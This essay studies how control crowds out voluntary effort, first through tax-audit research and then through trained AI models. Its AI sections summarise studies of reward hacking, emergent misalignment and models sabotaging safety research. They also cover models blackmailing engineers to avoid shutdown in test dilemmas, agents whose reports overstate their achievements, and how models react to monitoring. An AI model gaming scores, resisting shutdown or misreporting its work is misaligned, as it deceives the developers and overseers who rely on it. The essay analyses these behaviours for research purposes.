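It is also unclear whether a harsher sanction at the top always makes persuasion easier. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects this as a general rule. It cites research in which nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, but did worse when a violent group fought alongside it. Closing a factory is very different from armed struggle, but in both cases the party making the threat can lose some support.

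A government may also lack the power to carry out its threats. Braithwaite says in *responsive regulation* that poor countries struggle to escalate enforcement against powerful corporations, and proposes a version of the approach in which a network of organisations applies the pressure.

### Whether tax evasion pays

Most taxpayers never meet an inspector, so tax authorities depend even more on people who comply without supervision. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer called Smith who misunderstands a rule and claims too much. Smith apologises and pays if the auditor treats the claim as a misunderstanding, but if the auditor treats him as a cheat, he stops thinking about what he owes and concentrates on winning.

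Economists usually start with a less scrupulous taxpayer. In the model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, he treats evasion as a gamble. Let t be the tax rate, e the income he hides, p the chance of detection and θ the fine as a share of the evaded tax. If he cares only about the average outcome, his expected gain is:

te[1 − p(1 + θ)]

Suppose a taxpayer hides £10,000 from a 20 percent tax. He saves £2,000 if he gets away with it. If he is caught, he pays the £2,000 and a fine of the same size. With a 3 percent chance of detection, he gains £1,880 on average, and evasion would stop paying only if that chance reached 50 percent. Someone who dislikes risk would hide less.

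These odds are plausible. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports that British taxpayers who file their own returns had about a 2.8 percent chance of a targeted audit each year and a 0.04 percent chance of a random one. The highest fine was 100 percent of the tax due. Yet random audits found underpayments in only 36 percent of cases.

A sense of duty may explain some of this honesty, but much income is also hard to hide, because employers and banks report what they pay people and the tax authority can check those figures against tax returns. Advani and colleagues compare their results with those of a 2011 Danish study by Henrik Kleven and others. The table shows the share of each kind of income that people failed to report.

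| Type of income | Denmark | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% |

In Denmark, audits increased the income that people reported themselves in the following year, but not the income that third parties reported.

Economists can include this in the model by letting the chance of detection rise with the amount hidden. Suppose it rises by 5 percentage points for every £1,000 hidden, and the fine is again 100 percent. A selfish taxpayer then does best by hiding £5,000, with a 25 percent chance of detection. Hiding £10,000 gains him nothing on average. If his bank reports the income, detection is almost certain and he hides none of it. The same person may therefore declare all of his salary but leave out much of his cash income.

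Detection doesn't fully explain non-compliance, though. In Britain, third-party reporting predicted how much non-compliant people left out, but not whether people left anything out. Advani and colleagues suggest that people with different kinds of income may also differ in how much they mind cheating.

### Trust and power

In *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, the psychologists Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) combined duty and deterrence in their slippery-slope framework. Power is how able taxpayers think the authority is to detect and punish evasion. Trust is their belief that it works for the common good, which is close to the legitimacy that Tyler studied. Power produces enforced compliance and trust produces voluntary compliance. When either is complete, the other makes no difference.

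Kirchler and colleagues draw this as a curved surface and give no formula. A simple one has the same main feature, though it leaves out the diminishing returns they expect from raising either trust or power alone. If power P and trust T run from 0 to 1, let compliance be:

1 − (1 − P)(1 − T)

With trust at 0.8, raising the authority's power from 0.2 to 0.6 increases compliance from 0.84 to 0.92. But if the extra audits offend people and trust drops to 0.5, compliance falls to 0.80. In this example, tightening control reduces compliance if trust falls below 0.6.

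Audits can reduce trust because people may take them as a sign of distrust, which can start the kind of loop that Ghoshal and Moran warned about in firms. This is the slope in the framework's name. But audits can also increase trust if honest people see the authority catching cheats. The framework therefore can't predict whether more audits will help unless we know how people interpret them.

Kirchler and colleagues cite an American field experiment in which taxpayers received a warning that the authority would examine their next return closely. Compliance rose among people on low and middle incomes but fell among those on high incomes.

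Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test of the framework, reported in *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations*. They randomly assigned 14,509 students to one of four scenarios, in which the tax authority had high or low power and people's trust in it was high or low. Both trust and power increased the students' intention to pay. Voluntary compliance was highest when trust was high, and enforced compliance was highest when power was high.

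Power worked better when trust was low, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This fits the original framework, in which power adds less when trust is high. It may also be partly an artefact, since students who already intend to pay nearly everything can't raise their answers much.

The study used questionnaires, and participants paid no actual tax. Most were economics or business students aged 18 to 25, many of whom had probably never filed a return. *Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance* found support for the framework among 476 self-employed taxpayers, who have more experience with taxes and more opportunity to cheat, but it also used questionnaires. Because Batrancea and colleagues varied trust and power separately, their experiment can't show whether using power destroys trust, which is the part of the framework that matters most for the hidden cost of control.

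### What people report after an audit

In the basic model of tax evasion, an audit shouldn't change anyone's later behaviour, because taxpayers already know the odds and the penalty. But people may learn from an audit that the authority is stricter or less competent than they thought. In some laboratory experiments, people report less income right after an audit, apparently because they think another one is unlikely. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in craters, believing a second bomb wouldn't hit the same place.

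Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, compared 2,453 self-employed Americans who had had an ordinary audit with similar people who had not. The table shows how much the audits changed the income that the audited people later reported.

| Result of the audit | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Owed more tax | +64% | +44% |
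| Owed no more tax | −15% | −21% |
| All audited taxpayers | +10% | +2% |

The version published in 2020 puts the overall increase after one year at roughly 15 percent.

The decline among people who owed nothing more may reflect crowding out, as Beer and colleagues mention. Another possible explanation is that this group includes evaders whom the auditors failed to catch. They had learned that they could get away with it, so they had good reason to hide more the next time. The researchers also couldn't know which unaudited people would have passed an audit. If the comparison group included people hiding income, it may be a poor guide to what honest taxpayers would have reported.

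British data don't show the same decline. Advani and colleagues used a programme that had selected more than 53,000 tax returns at random. They compared people who had already passed an audit with people who would pass one later, so they didn't have to guess who was honest. On average, people whose returns were correct didn't change what they reported. Four years after the audit, those who had made errors were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report higher tax than before it. The measure only recorded whether someone's tax had gone up, so it could miss some changes in the amount.

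The authorities collected an average of £826 per person audited directly, and another £1,230 over the next five years because people reported more. In the 2023 version of *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, this change in reporting accounts for 60 to 65 percent of the revenue from an audit.

The effect lasted longest for steady income. Six years after its peak, the increase in reported pension income was still about 80 percent of its peak size, while the increases in self-employment and dividend income had faded within a few years. Advani and colleagues think this is because the authority learns from an audit what someone earns. A pensioner who reports half as much the next year will look suspicious, whereas a shopkeeper who does so may just have had a bad year. If they are right, most of the lasting benefit comes from better information, and people need not have become more honest or more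 afraid.

How the authority conducts an audit may also matter. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans and compared in-person audits with audits by mail. An "early" audit is one that began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return.

| Type of audit | Change in reported tax |
|---|---|
| In person, early | +42% on average over two years |
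| In person, late | +21% |
| By mail, early | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second |
| By mail, late | +26% in the first year |

Frey expected control to do more damage in personal relationships, but here the only declines followed audits by mail. In-person audits are more thorough, though, so they may simply deter people more. They also cost much more, an average of $6,418 compared with $564 by mail. In a survey, most people who had been audited by mail said they had never been audited, so many of them probably did not feel insulted by it. The impersonal letter alone cannot explain the decline either, because late audits by mail had the opposite effect. The researchers don't know why the timing matters.

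### When audits of honest people backfire

An honest person can respond to an audit by declaring less income only if he has income that he could hide. Someone whose employer reports his whole salary to the tax authority may be furious about an audit, but he will still pay the same tax. The risk is greatest among self-employed people who have been declaring cash that nobody else reports. The authority learns little from an audit about how much cash they will earn next year, so the audit does little to stop them from declaring less.

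The British results suggest that most honest people don't retaliate when they are audited. The authority chose them at random but used the same language as in a targeted audit, so they couldn't tell the difference and could easily have thought they were under suspicion. On average, they still reported as before. The American decline is a reason for caution, but it may have more to do with people who got away with cheating than with honest people who were offended.

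If the American estimates are right and the two groups have similar incomes, audits raise reported income after one year unless more than 81 percent of the people audited owe nothing more. After three years, the threshold is 68 percent. A tax authority that chose its targets badly could therefore reduce the income people report even as its auditors collected money from the few evaders they found.

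The tax authority could test whether its audits offend honest taxpayers by changing the letter it sends to those who pass. It could thank a randomly chosen group and explain why it checked their returns, and send the rest the usual notice. If the first group later declared more of the income that only taxpayers themselves can report than the second, distrust was probably part of the problem.

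## Which crowding-out mechanisms could operate in trained AI systems

The insurance company could replace its clerk with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and most AI agents. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and then trains it further to reinforce desired conduct, such as answering politely and refusing to help with crimes. Whether the manager's controls could make this model less careful depends on which of the human mechanisms can operate in it.

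Control can affect a model by three routes:

- **The current conversation.** A line such as "a supervisor will review every file" can change what the model does for as long as the line is in front of it.
- **Reactions learned from text.** The model has absorbed many descriptions of how people respond to distrust, and a line like that may prompt it to respond the same way.
- **Further training.** Rewards, penalties and examples change the model itself, so an effect can appear in conversations where nobody mentions control.

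Unlike a clerk, who can resent a manager's remark for days, a model with no stored memory can't carry resentment from one conversation to the next. But the effects of training last across conversations, and every copy of the model has them.

The table sets out what each mechanism requires and how a researcher could detect it.

| Mechanism | What the agent must have | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
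| Inference about the principal's beliefs | Something it doesn't know, and the ability to treat control as evidence | A rule does less harm if a random draw imposed it |
| Conformity | Uncertainty about how to behave, and a tendency to copy others | A rule does more harm if the principal has seen how other AI agents behave |
| Reciprocity | A tendency to repay kindness or unkindness at some cost | It works worse for whoever restricted it than for anyone else |
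| Need for autonomy | Something that pressure frustrates, whatever the pressure implies | Randomly imposed pressure harms its work after the pressure ends |
| Self-perception | A picture of itself that its own conduct can change | The same conduct in training has different later effects depending on the reason for it |
| Displacement of effort | A score that leaves something out | Unscored work gets worse as the score matters more, whatever anyone says about trust |

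### Reactions within a conversation

A capable model can probably draw inferences from control. If its instructions require human approval for every claim from one town, it may conclude that those claims are often fraudulent. That could make it more careful, but it might also draw discouraging conclusions from other controls. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five models a wide range of tasks, sometimes preceded by a short statement. When the statement said that the task was probably too hard and that effort would make no real difference, another model judged their answers to be worse and to show less effort. The experiment shows that models respond to an explicit discouraging statement, but not that they would infer the same thing from being supervised, since a supervisor's rule only hints at it.

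Nahum and colleagues found that mentioning punishment raised the motivation models reported and made them more likely to choose the threatened task over another one, contrary to what crowding out would predict. However, they measured these effects while the threat was in force. The equivalent of Deci's free-choice test would withdraw the threat before letting the model choose a task. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

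There is little reason so far to think that models need autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, although a model could imitate people who do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does worry about pressure. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They hope Claude will act from a sense of security, because fear "can crowd out authentic engagement". They base this claim on how anxious people behave and don't report testing it on Claude.

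Conformity is easier to imagine, since a model is first trained to predict what comes next, including what a character of a given kind would do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse if the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, a model falls back on what it has learned to expect of AIs, partly from science fiction. If they are right, a list of forbidden crimes might do some harm by suggesting that AI agents commit them.

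The evidence on reciprocity comes from older models and is mixed. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 divide $10 with another player. It sent $6.9 on average if the other player could return some of the money and $6.3 if not, while people in an earlier study had sent $6.0 and $3.6. The model's generosity depended much less than people's on the prospect of a return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues ran similar games with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in the winter of 2023–24. All three returned money without being told to be unselfish, but their reactions to the other player's choices looked random. Control aversion requires such reactions to be stable. Current models may well be more consistent.

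The money in these games is also imaginary, so the model gives up nothing real. People who played Falk and Kosfeld's game for a flat fee were in a similar position, and the hidden costs of control were unusually large among them.

### What people write about control

A model that learns from text how people react to distrust may reproduce a stronger reaction than most people show in their behaviour, because text mostly records what people say about being controlled. A clerk who hates a new rule may complain about it online, and novelists and management writers like stories about petty bosses, but little is written about clerks who grumble and then work as before. In the experiments, too, people's complaints about control suggested a stronger reaction than they showed when money was at stake.

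This is inferred from the human experiments and has not been shown in models, and later training in helpfulness could weaken or remove the reaction. A researcher could test the inference by asking a model to predict how much agents will give in the paid and unpaid versions of a new experiment whose results it could not have read. If the inference is right, the model should overestimate the harm from control mainly in the paid version.

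### What a narrow rule may teach

In Lepper and Greene's account, children infer their motives from their own conduct. Training could affect a model similarly if the model has a general picture of the character it plays and narrow training changes that picture.

Askell and colleagues believe that training Claude to follow even a narrow rule can affect its broader character. They imagine teaching Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might then conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs, and that trait could show up in unrelated work. They therefore prefer to cultivate judgement and to explain the rules they do impose. They also accept that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for someone to talk the model into bad behaviour.

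The constitution offers this example as a risk and cites no experiment on it, but other research shows that narrow training can have broad effects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Harmless training examples can also produce it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some emergent misalignment.

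Neither experiment involved an overcautious rule. To test the constitution's example, a developer could train one copy of a model on the rule about professional help and another on answers that recommend such help only when it is useful. If Askell and colleagues are right, the first copy should protect itself at the user's expense in unrelated tasks, such as settling an insurance claim.

### When the developer permits cheating

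A model "reward hacks" when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write one that quits before the tests run. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to reward hack in training also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely stopped the misconduct from spreading to other situations, although the models still reward hacked.

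*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment with an open model and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so models could pass them only by cheating. In some runs, the instructions added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models that cheated with this permission scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. An earlier replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the setting.

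The resemblance to self-perception is striking. A model that cheats against its developer's apparent wishes learns to behave like a cheat in general, while one that cheats with permission has another explanation for the same act. But Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that requires no picture of oneself. When a model learns from examples, training adjusts it to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −ln p

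Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the example answer. If p is 1 percent, the penalty is 4.6. If the instructions ask for such answers and raise p to 50 percent, the penalty is 0.7. With a smaller penalty, there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole.

The content of the instructions matters. Tan and colleagues found that a very similar prompt that left out the bad behaviour gave no protection. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than ones that asked for the bad behaviour. Yet in one of their experiments, the technique became much less effective when the prompt told the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution was correct, a difference that a person weighing reasons for his own conduct would hardly notice.

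The model may also learn to tie the behaviour to the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time when the training prompt pointed out a loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that line. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of inoculation's protection to training with any fixed prompt. It also cites work in which inoculation only partly prevented reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

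Bad behaviour that training has tied to a prompt can return when a similar prompt appears. Dubiński and colleagues studied models that had learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with similar wording about preparing a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. In other experiments, prompts that resembled the training prompt but meant the opposite also brought back bad behaviour. A person who had really concluded "I only did it because they allowed it" would not start behaving badly on hearing a similar phrase.

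Jose and Stastny tested the link with beliefs more directly. Before teaching a model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view, even when challenged in a debate. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If models judged themselves by their stated beliefs, the documents should have protected it. The researchers used only one base model and far less text than its original training had, so a larger effort might succeed. Still, their result is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what training has taught it.

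### Good conduct under orders

If asking for bad conduct during training stops it from becoming a habit, demanding good conduct might stop good conduct from becoming a habit too. Tan and colleagues showed this effect with a harmless trait, using a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always capitalize your responses", and the prompt was then removed, the model answered in Spanish but used almost no capitals.

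A developer who trained a model on careful work under constant threats of audits could likewise end up with a model that is careful only when someone mentions audits. This would closely parallel Deci's puzzle experiment, because the loss would appear after the pressure had ended. Conscientiousness is very different from writing in capital letters, but a finding by Kutasov and colleagues points the same way. They report, without giving figures, that training on well-behaved answers reduced misconduct more when the answers followed an instruction to be ruthless. Good conduct that goes against the instructions is more surprising, so by Tan and colleagues' reasoning it should change the model more.

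In a simple experiment, a developer could train two copies of a model on identical careful answers, include a threat of audits in the training prompts for only one copy, and then compare their work when the prompt mentions no audits.

### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in their dilemmas. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.

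| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good conduct in situations almost identical to the test helped surprisingly little. Training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data. It also led to better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

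One reason may be that examples alone are ambiguous. Anthropic makes this argument for a related method, in which a model studies documents about its principles before it sees examples of good conduct. A hundred examples of an AI declining to blackmail someone are consistent with both "respect people" and "avoid getting caught".

This looks like internalisation, because the good conduct carries over to situations that the training never mentioned. But a person can reject a bad reason, whereas training makes a model more likely to produce the reasons in its examples, presumably including bad ones. The trained models also still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the values as their own.

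We also can't be certain that the reasons made the difference. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. Better answers usually contain better reasons, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of better answers overall. It also compares only different ways of teaching the same conduct, so it can help us decide whether to explain a rule but not whether to have one.

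The results from documents are less certain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and the same number about AIs that behaved badly. After reasoning training, the two resulting models no longer differed consistently in realistic tests. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed their document training with training that rewarded harmless behaviour. Documents may need that kind of reinforcement to have a lasting effect.

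### Neglect without resentment

Displacement of effort does not require feelings, beliefs or a self-image. Suppose an AI system could be trained to handle claims in either of two ways. The first scores 90 for accuracy and 40 for the clarity of its letters to claimants, and the second scores 85 and 80. If the developer measures only accuracy, training favours the first, although the second is better overall. Any process that optimises one measure can have this effect if other qualities compete with the measured one, as in the multitask model.

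In the extreme case, reward hacking, the score goes up but the real work doesn't get done. A milder version may already be common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports convince reviewers of achievements that don't exist, and says that a reviewer's rating can be a surprisingly poor guide to progress. Training that rewards whatever convinces a reviewer would produce this pattern, but these observations come from using AI agents and don't establish what caused the behaviour.

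Training on dilemmas like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the broader audit, so a developer who looked only at the test would overestimate the improvement. The training did not displace misbehaviour, since nothing got worse.

To prevent displacement during training, the developer has to measure more of what matters or put less weight on the measure it has. Apologising for the controls or explaining them in the prompt should not help.

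### Whether a model has anything to crowd out

Displacement aside, a sceptic might say that crowding out can't happen to a model because it has no voluntary motivation to lose. The clerk has a sense of duty before his manager makes any rules, whereas a model is helpful because its developer trained it to be, so all of its good conduct is in a sense enforced. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail supports this view. Where safety training had left gaps, the models behaved worse rather than falling back on natural goodwill.

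But the origin of a motive doesn't settle whether control can weaken it. Parents and teachers shaped the clerk's sense of duty too, partly with rewards and punishments. Measuring a hidden cost requires only a baseline without the extra control. Trained models often do more than anyone has asked. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one. If a model stopped doing this after the company introduced a strict rule, the company's loss would be much like the clerk's 22 missing checks.

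Models also show fairly stable preferences that control could disturb. In Nahum and colleagues' study, when a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale in separate conversations. The model may only have learned from text that people find tasks like counting to a billion dull, but control could still change its choices.

The reply shows that a model can lose good conduct, as it does when training causes emergent misalignment. It doesn't show that the model has motives like the clerk's. The sceptic's point also means that a company should compare its model under the new rule with the same trained model without it, because almost any control would look good next to a model that had received no safety training.

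## How AI models respond to being watched, and what heavy oversight costs

A company can test a control more easily on a model than on a clerk, because it can give the same model the same claim twice and mention monitoring in only one of the two runs. Researchers have begun to run such comparisons, but most measure what a model discloses or how it writes, and few measure how hard it works.

### Telling a model that someone is monitoring it

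Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Mehta counted how often they mentioned the hint. In some trials, Mehta also told the models that researchers were monitoring and logging their reasoning, and asked them to make sure it was accurate.

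Models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials without the notice and in 21.8 percent of 1,911 trials with it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the true average effect probably lies between a fall of about 1 percentage point and a rise of about 4. But the request for accuracy should have increased disclosure, so it may have hidden a small negative reaction to being watched.

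The average also combines four models in which disclosure rose with seven in which it fell. Disclosure rose from 7 to 15 percent in Claude Opus 4, for example, and fell from 29 to 25 percent in Kimi K2 Thinking. Most models had only about 200 trials in each condition, so chance could explain many of these changes. Still, a company that uses one model can't rely on the average of 11.

A smaller experiment in the same study recorded accuracy, which is a closer measure of effort. Models answered 43.6 percent of questions correctly without the notice and 44.1 percent with it. This result shows no sign of a hidden cost, but with about 220 trials in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a drop of several percentage points.

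### Who is said to be watching

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) varied the observer. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. The researchers measured how much the variety of words increased from the first round to the last.

| What the prompt described | Increase in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
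|---|---|---|
| University researchers evaluating the debate | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Unnamed observers evaluating it | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor evaluating it | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| No monitoring | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers as an audience, without evaluation | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo see partial evidence here that models react more strongly to human evaluators than to automated ones. But only the first and last rows differed significantly in word variety, so the gap between the human and AI evaluators could easily be due to chance. The audience condition clearly produced longer messages, though only by about 3 percent.

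The researchers also read the messages. Agents made much the same arguments at the same depth in every condition, but they used more numbered lists and bold headings when university researchers were observing them. If the insurance company's model reacted like this, its reports would look more organised under supervision, but its decisions would be no better. A reviewer who judged the reports by their appearance would think that supervision had improved the decisions.

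### Why any added sentence can change the result

A language model generates each word from everything in its prompt, so even an irrelevant sentence can change its answer. Medical researchers handle a similar problem, that patients can improve after taking any pill, by giving some patients a placebo. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) used the placebo method with prompts in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*

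In the study, AI agents repaired faulty programs, sometimes with a cap on the number of tokens they could use. Some prompts stated the token budget, while others had a sentence of similar length that described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations. The main results come from one open model, with 544 runs in each condition.

| Cap enforced | Added sentence | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
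| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% |

Nabi and colleagues found that telling the agent its budget did not significantly change its success rate compared with a placebo (−2.8 points). The success rate was 4.4 points higher with the announced cap than with the silent one, but the placebo raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, they would have attributed the 4.4-point gain to stating the budget.

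The placebo effect is more than six times as large as the effect of Mehta's monitoring notice. Mehta compared prompts containing the notice with prompts that had no added sentence, so the 1.1-point effect could combine a reaction to monitoring with a reaction to the extra text, and the two could work in opposite directions. The debate experiment is less prone to this problem because every prompt contained a notice.

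The placebo was not entirely neutral, since it mentioned evaluations. Nabi and colleagues think any sentence would probably have had a similar effect, but they tested only one and can't rule out that mentioning evaluations improved the agent's work, which would be the opposite of a hidden cost. A better experiment on monitoring would compare several notices with several unrelated sentences of the same length.

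### Contracts between models

In *The AI agent's dilemma*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) had language models play both the principal and the agent. The principal chose an incentive contract, a trust-based contract or a bonus contract, and the agent then chose how much costly effort to exert. According to Malenfant's (2026) summary in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, the models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust. When they deliberated more, their behavior came closer to what standard theory predicts.

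This preference doesn't show that control works on models. Most of Fehr and Rockenbach's human principals also threatened a fine, although those who refrained earned more. With people, the choice of contract matters partly because an incentive may convey mistrust, as *Incentives Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* notes. To find out whether the choice matters with models, researchers would have to compare the same model's effort under both contracts at identical payoffs.

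Falk and Kosfeld's game would be a more direct test, but nobody appears to have published a version played by current models. Such a version would need a condition in which the rules set the minimum, as in the original, and a placebo sentence in the condition with no minimum.

The nearest results come from other games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the older Qwen 2.5 family play a ten-round public-goods game. People's contributions usually decline in this game, but the models' contributions stayed the same or rose. If these models hardly react to free-riders, they may not react much to being distrusted either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models chose before each round between two institutions, one of which had no sanctions. Because the models chose their own rules, the design can't show how they respond to restrictions imposed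 by others.

### How many models are opportunists

Among people, control is worthwhile if the gains from opportunists exceed the losses from those who are control-averse. Nobody knows how common each type is among AI systems, and the evidence conflicts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that AI agents broke contracts when it was convenient, and concludes that they will need real incentives to comply. By contrast, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that models without special training cooperated too much and responded little to incentives.

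Malenfant's own experiment suggests the answer depends on the model. An agent could keep a reward for itself, or give it up and pay to discover a danger that threatened its partner. When helping would leave the agent worse off, Claude Fable 5 helped 97.9 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 helped 46.3 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices closely followed its own payoff, and it never helped when the loss was just large enough to make helping unprofitable. All three models understood the payoffs perfectly.

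Whether a model helps also depends on the situation. In those trials, the partner was certain to do its part. When the partner was another copy of the model, which might not help, Fable 5 helped only 5.6 percent of the time at a moderate cost. This wasn't necessarily selfish, since the model may have concluded that helping was pointless. Still, a company couldn't safely classify the model from either result alone.

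A company that replaces 100 clerks with 100 copies of one model also loses the mixture of people that the break-even calculation assumes. If a certain kind of claim leads one copy to cheat, it will probably lead the others to cheat too. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training rewards to an incomplete contract, which can't cover every case, so nobody can be sure what the resulting agent is trying to achieve.

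### When one failure outweighs many small losses

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, an opportunist could cost the principal only the points he didn't give. An AI agent with access to a company's payments could cause much more damage. Let f be the chance of a serious failure in one job, F the loss it would cause, and d the share of failures that oversight prevents. Let c be what oversight costs per job, h the value of the effort that it discourages, and w the share of failures that the agent would have reported if left free but no longer reports under control. Oversight pays if:

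f(d − w)F > c + h

Suppose each failure costs the insurance company 1 million euros, and oversight prevents half of all failures but costs 3 euros per claim, of which 1 euro is the running cost and 2 euros are lost effort. If w is zero, oversight saves money when there are more than 6 failures per million claims, or one every 20 months at 100,000 claims a year. Even a substantial hidden cost would therefore rarely justify leaving such a system unsupervised.

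The term w could change this. If control discouraged the agent from reporting a fifth of the failures, the threshold would rise to 10 per million, and if it discouraged the agent from reporting half, oversight would never be worthwhile. No experiment has yet measured w for models. In people, control often reduced the extra things they did voluntarily, and giving a warning that nobody asked for is one of these.

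The calculation can also justify almost any control if someone enters a large enough loss. It is more useful for judging each additional check. If a second check cost the same 3 euros but prevented another 1 percent of failures, it would be worth the money only if there were more than 300 failures per million claims.

Strong restrictions should have the smallest hidden costs, as the highest minimum did in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, because they leave little voluntary cooperation to withdraw. An agent that can't reach the payment system can't make a fraudulent payment, however it reacts to the restriction. A prompt that only forbids fraud doesn't make it impossible, so the company would face any bad reaction without being sure of a benefit. But no restriction can force an agent to think carefully about an unusual claim, so hidden costs could still matter for that kind of work.

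### Oversight that sends less of a signal

Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave more when the rules set the minimum than when the principal imposed it. Similarly, an AI model may react less to monitoring that covers every model under a general policy than to a prompt that singles it out for past mistakes. This prediction comes from the human evidence and the signalling models, and researchers have not tested it on AI agents.

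The company can also leave any mention of monitoring out of the prompt and inspect the records afterwards. Monitoring that clerks don't know about can't deter them, but the company may lose less deterrence by hiding it from models, since Mehta's notice changed so little. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive in an AI contract works only if the agent's policy can act on it.

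Hiding the monitoring entirely would be risky, because accounts of it could reach the text used to train later models, and those models might then assume that someone is always secretly watching. The company could avoid this by publishing a policy of monitoring all its AI agents, without repeating the policy in each prompt.

### Costs that remain without resentment

Nabi and colleagues capped an agent's tokens without mentioning the cap in the prompt, so the prompt gave the agent nothing to resent. Successful repairs fell by 20 points because the agent ran out of tokens. The cap also cut the tokens used per successful repair by a factor of almost 12, so it could still be worthwhile where a failed repair does little harm.

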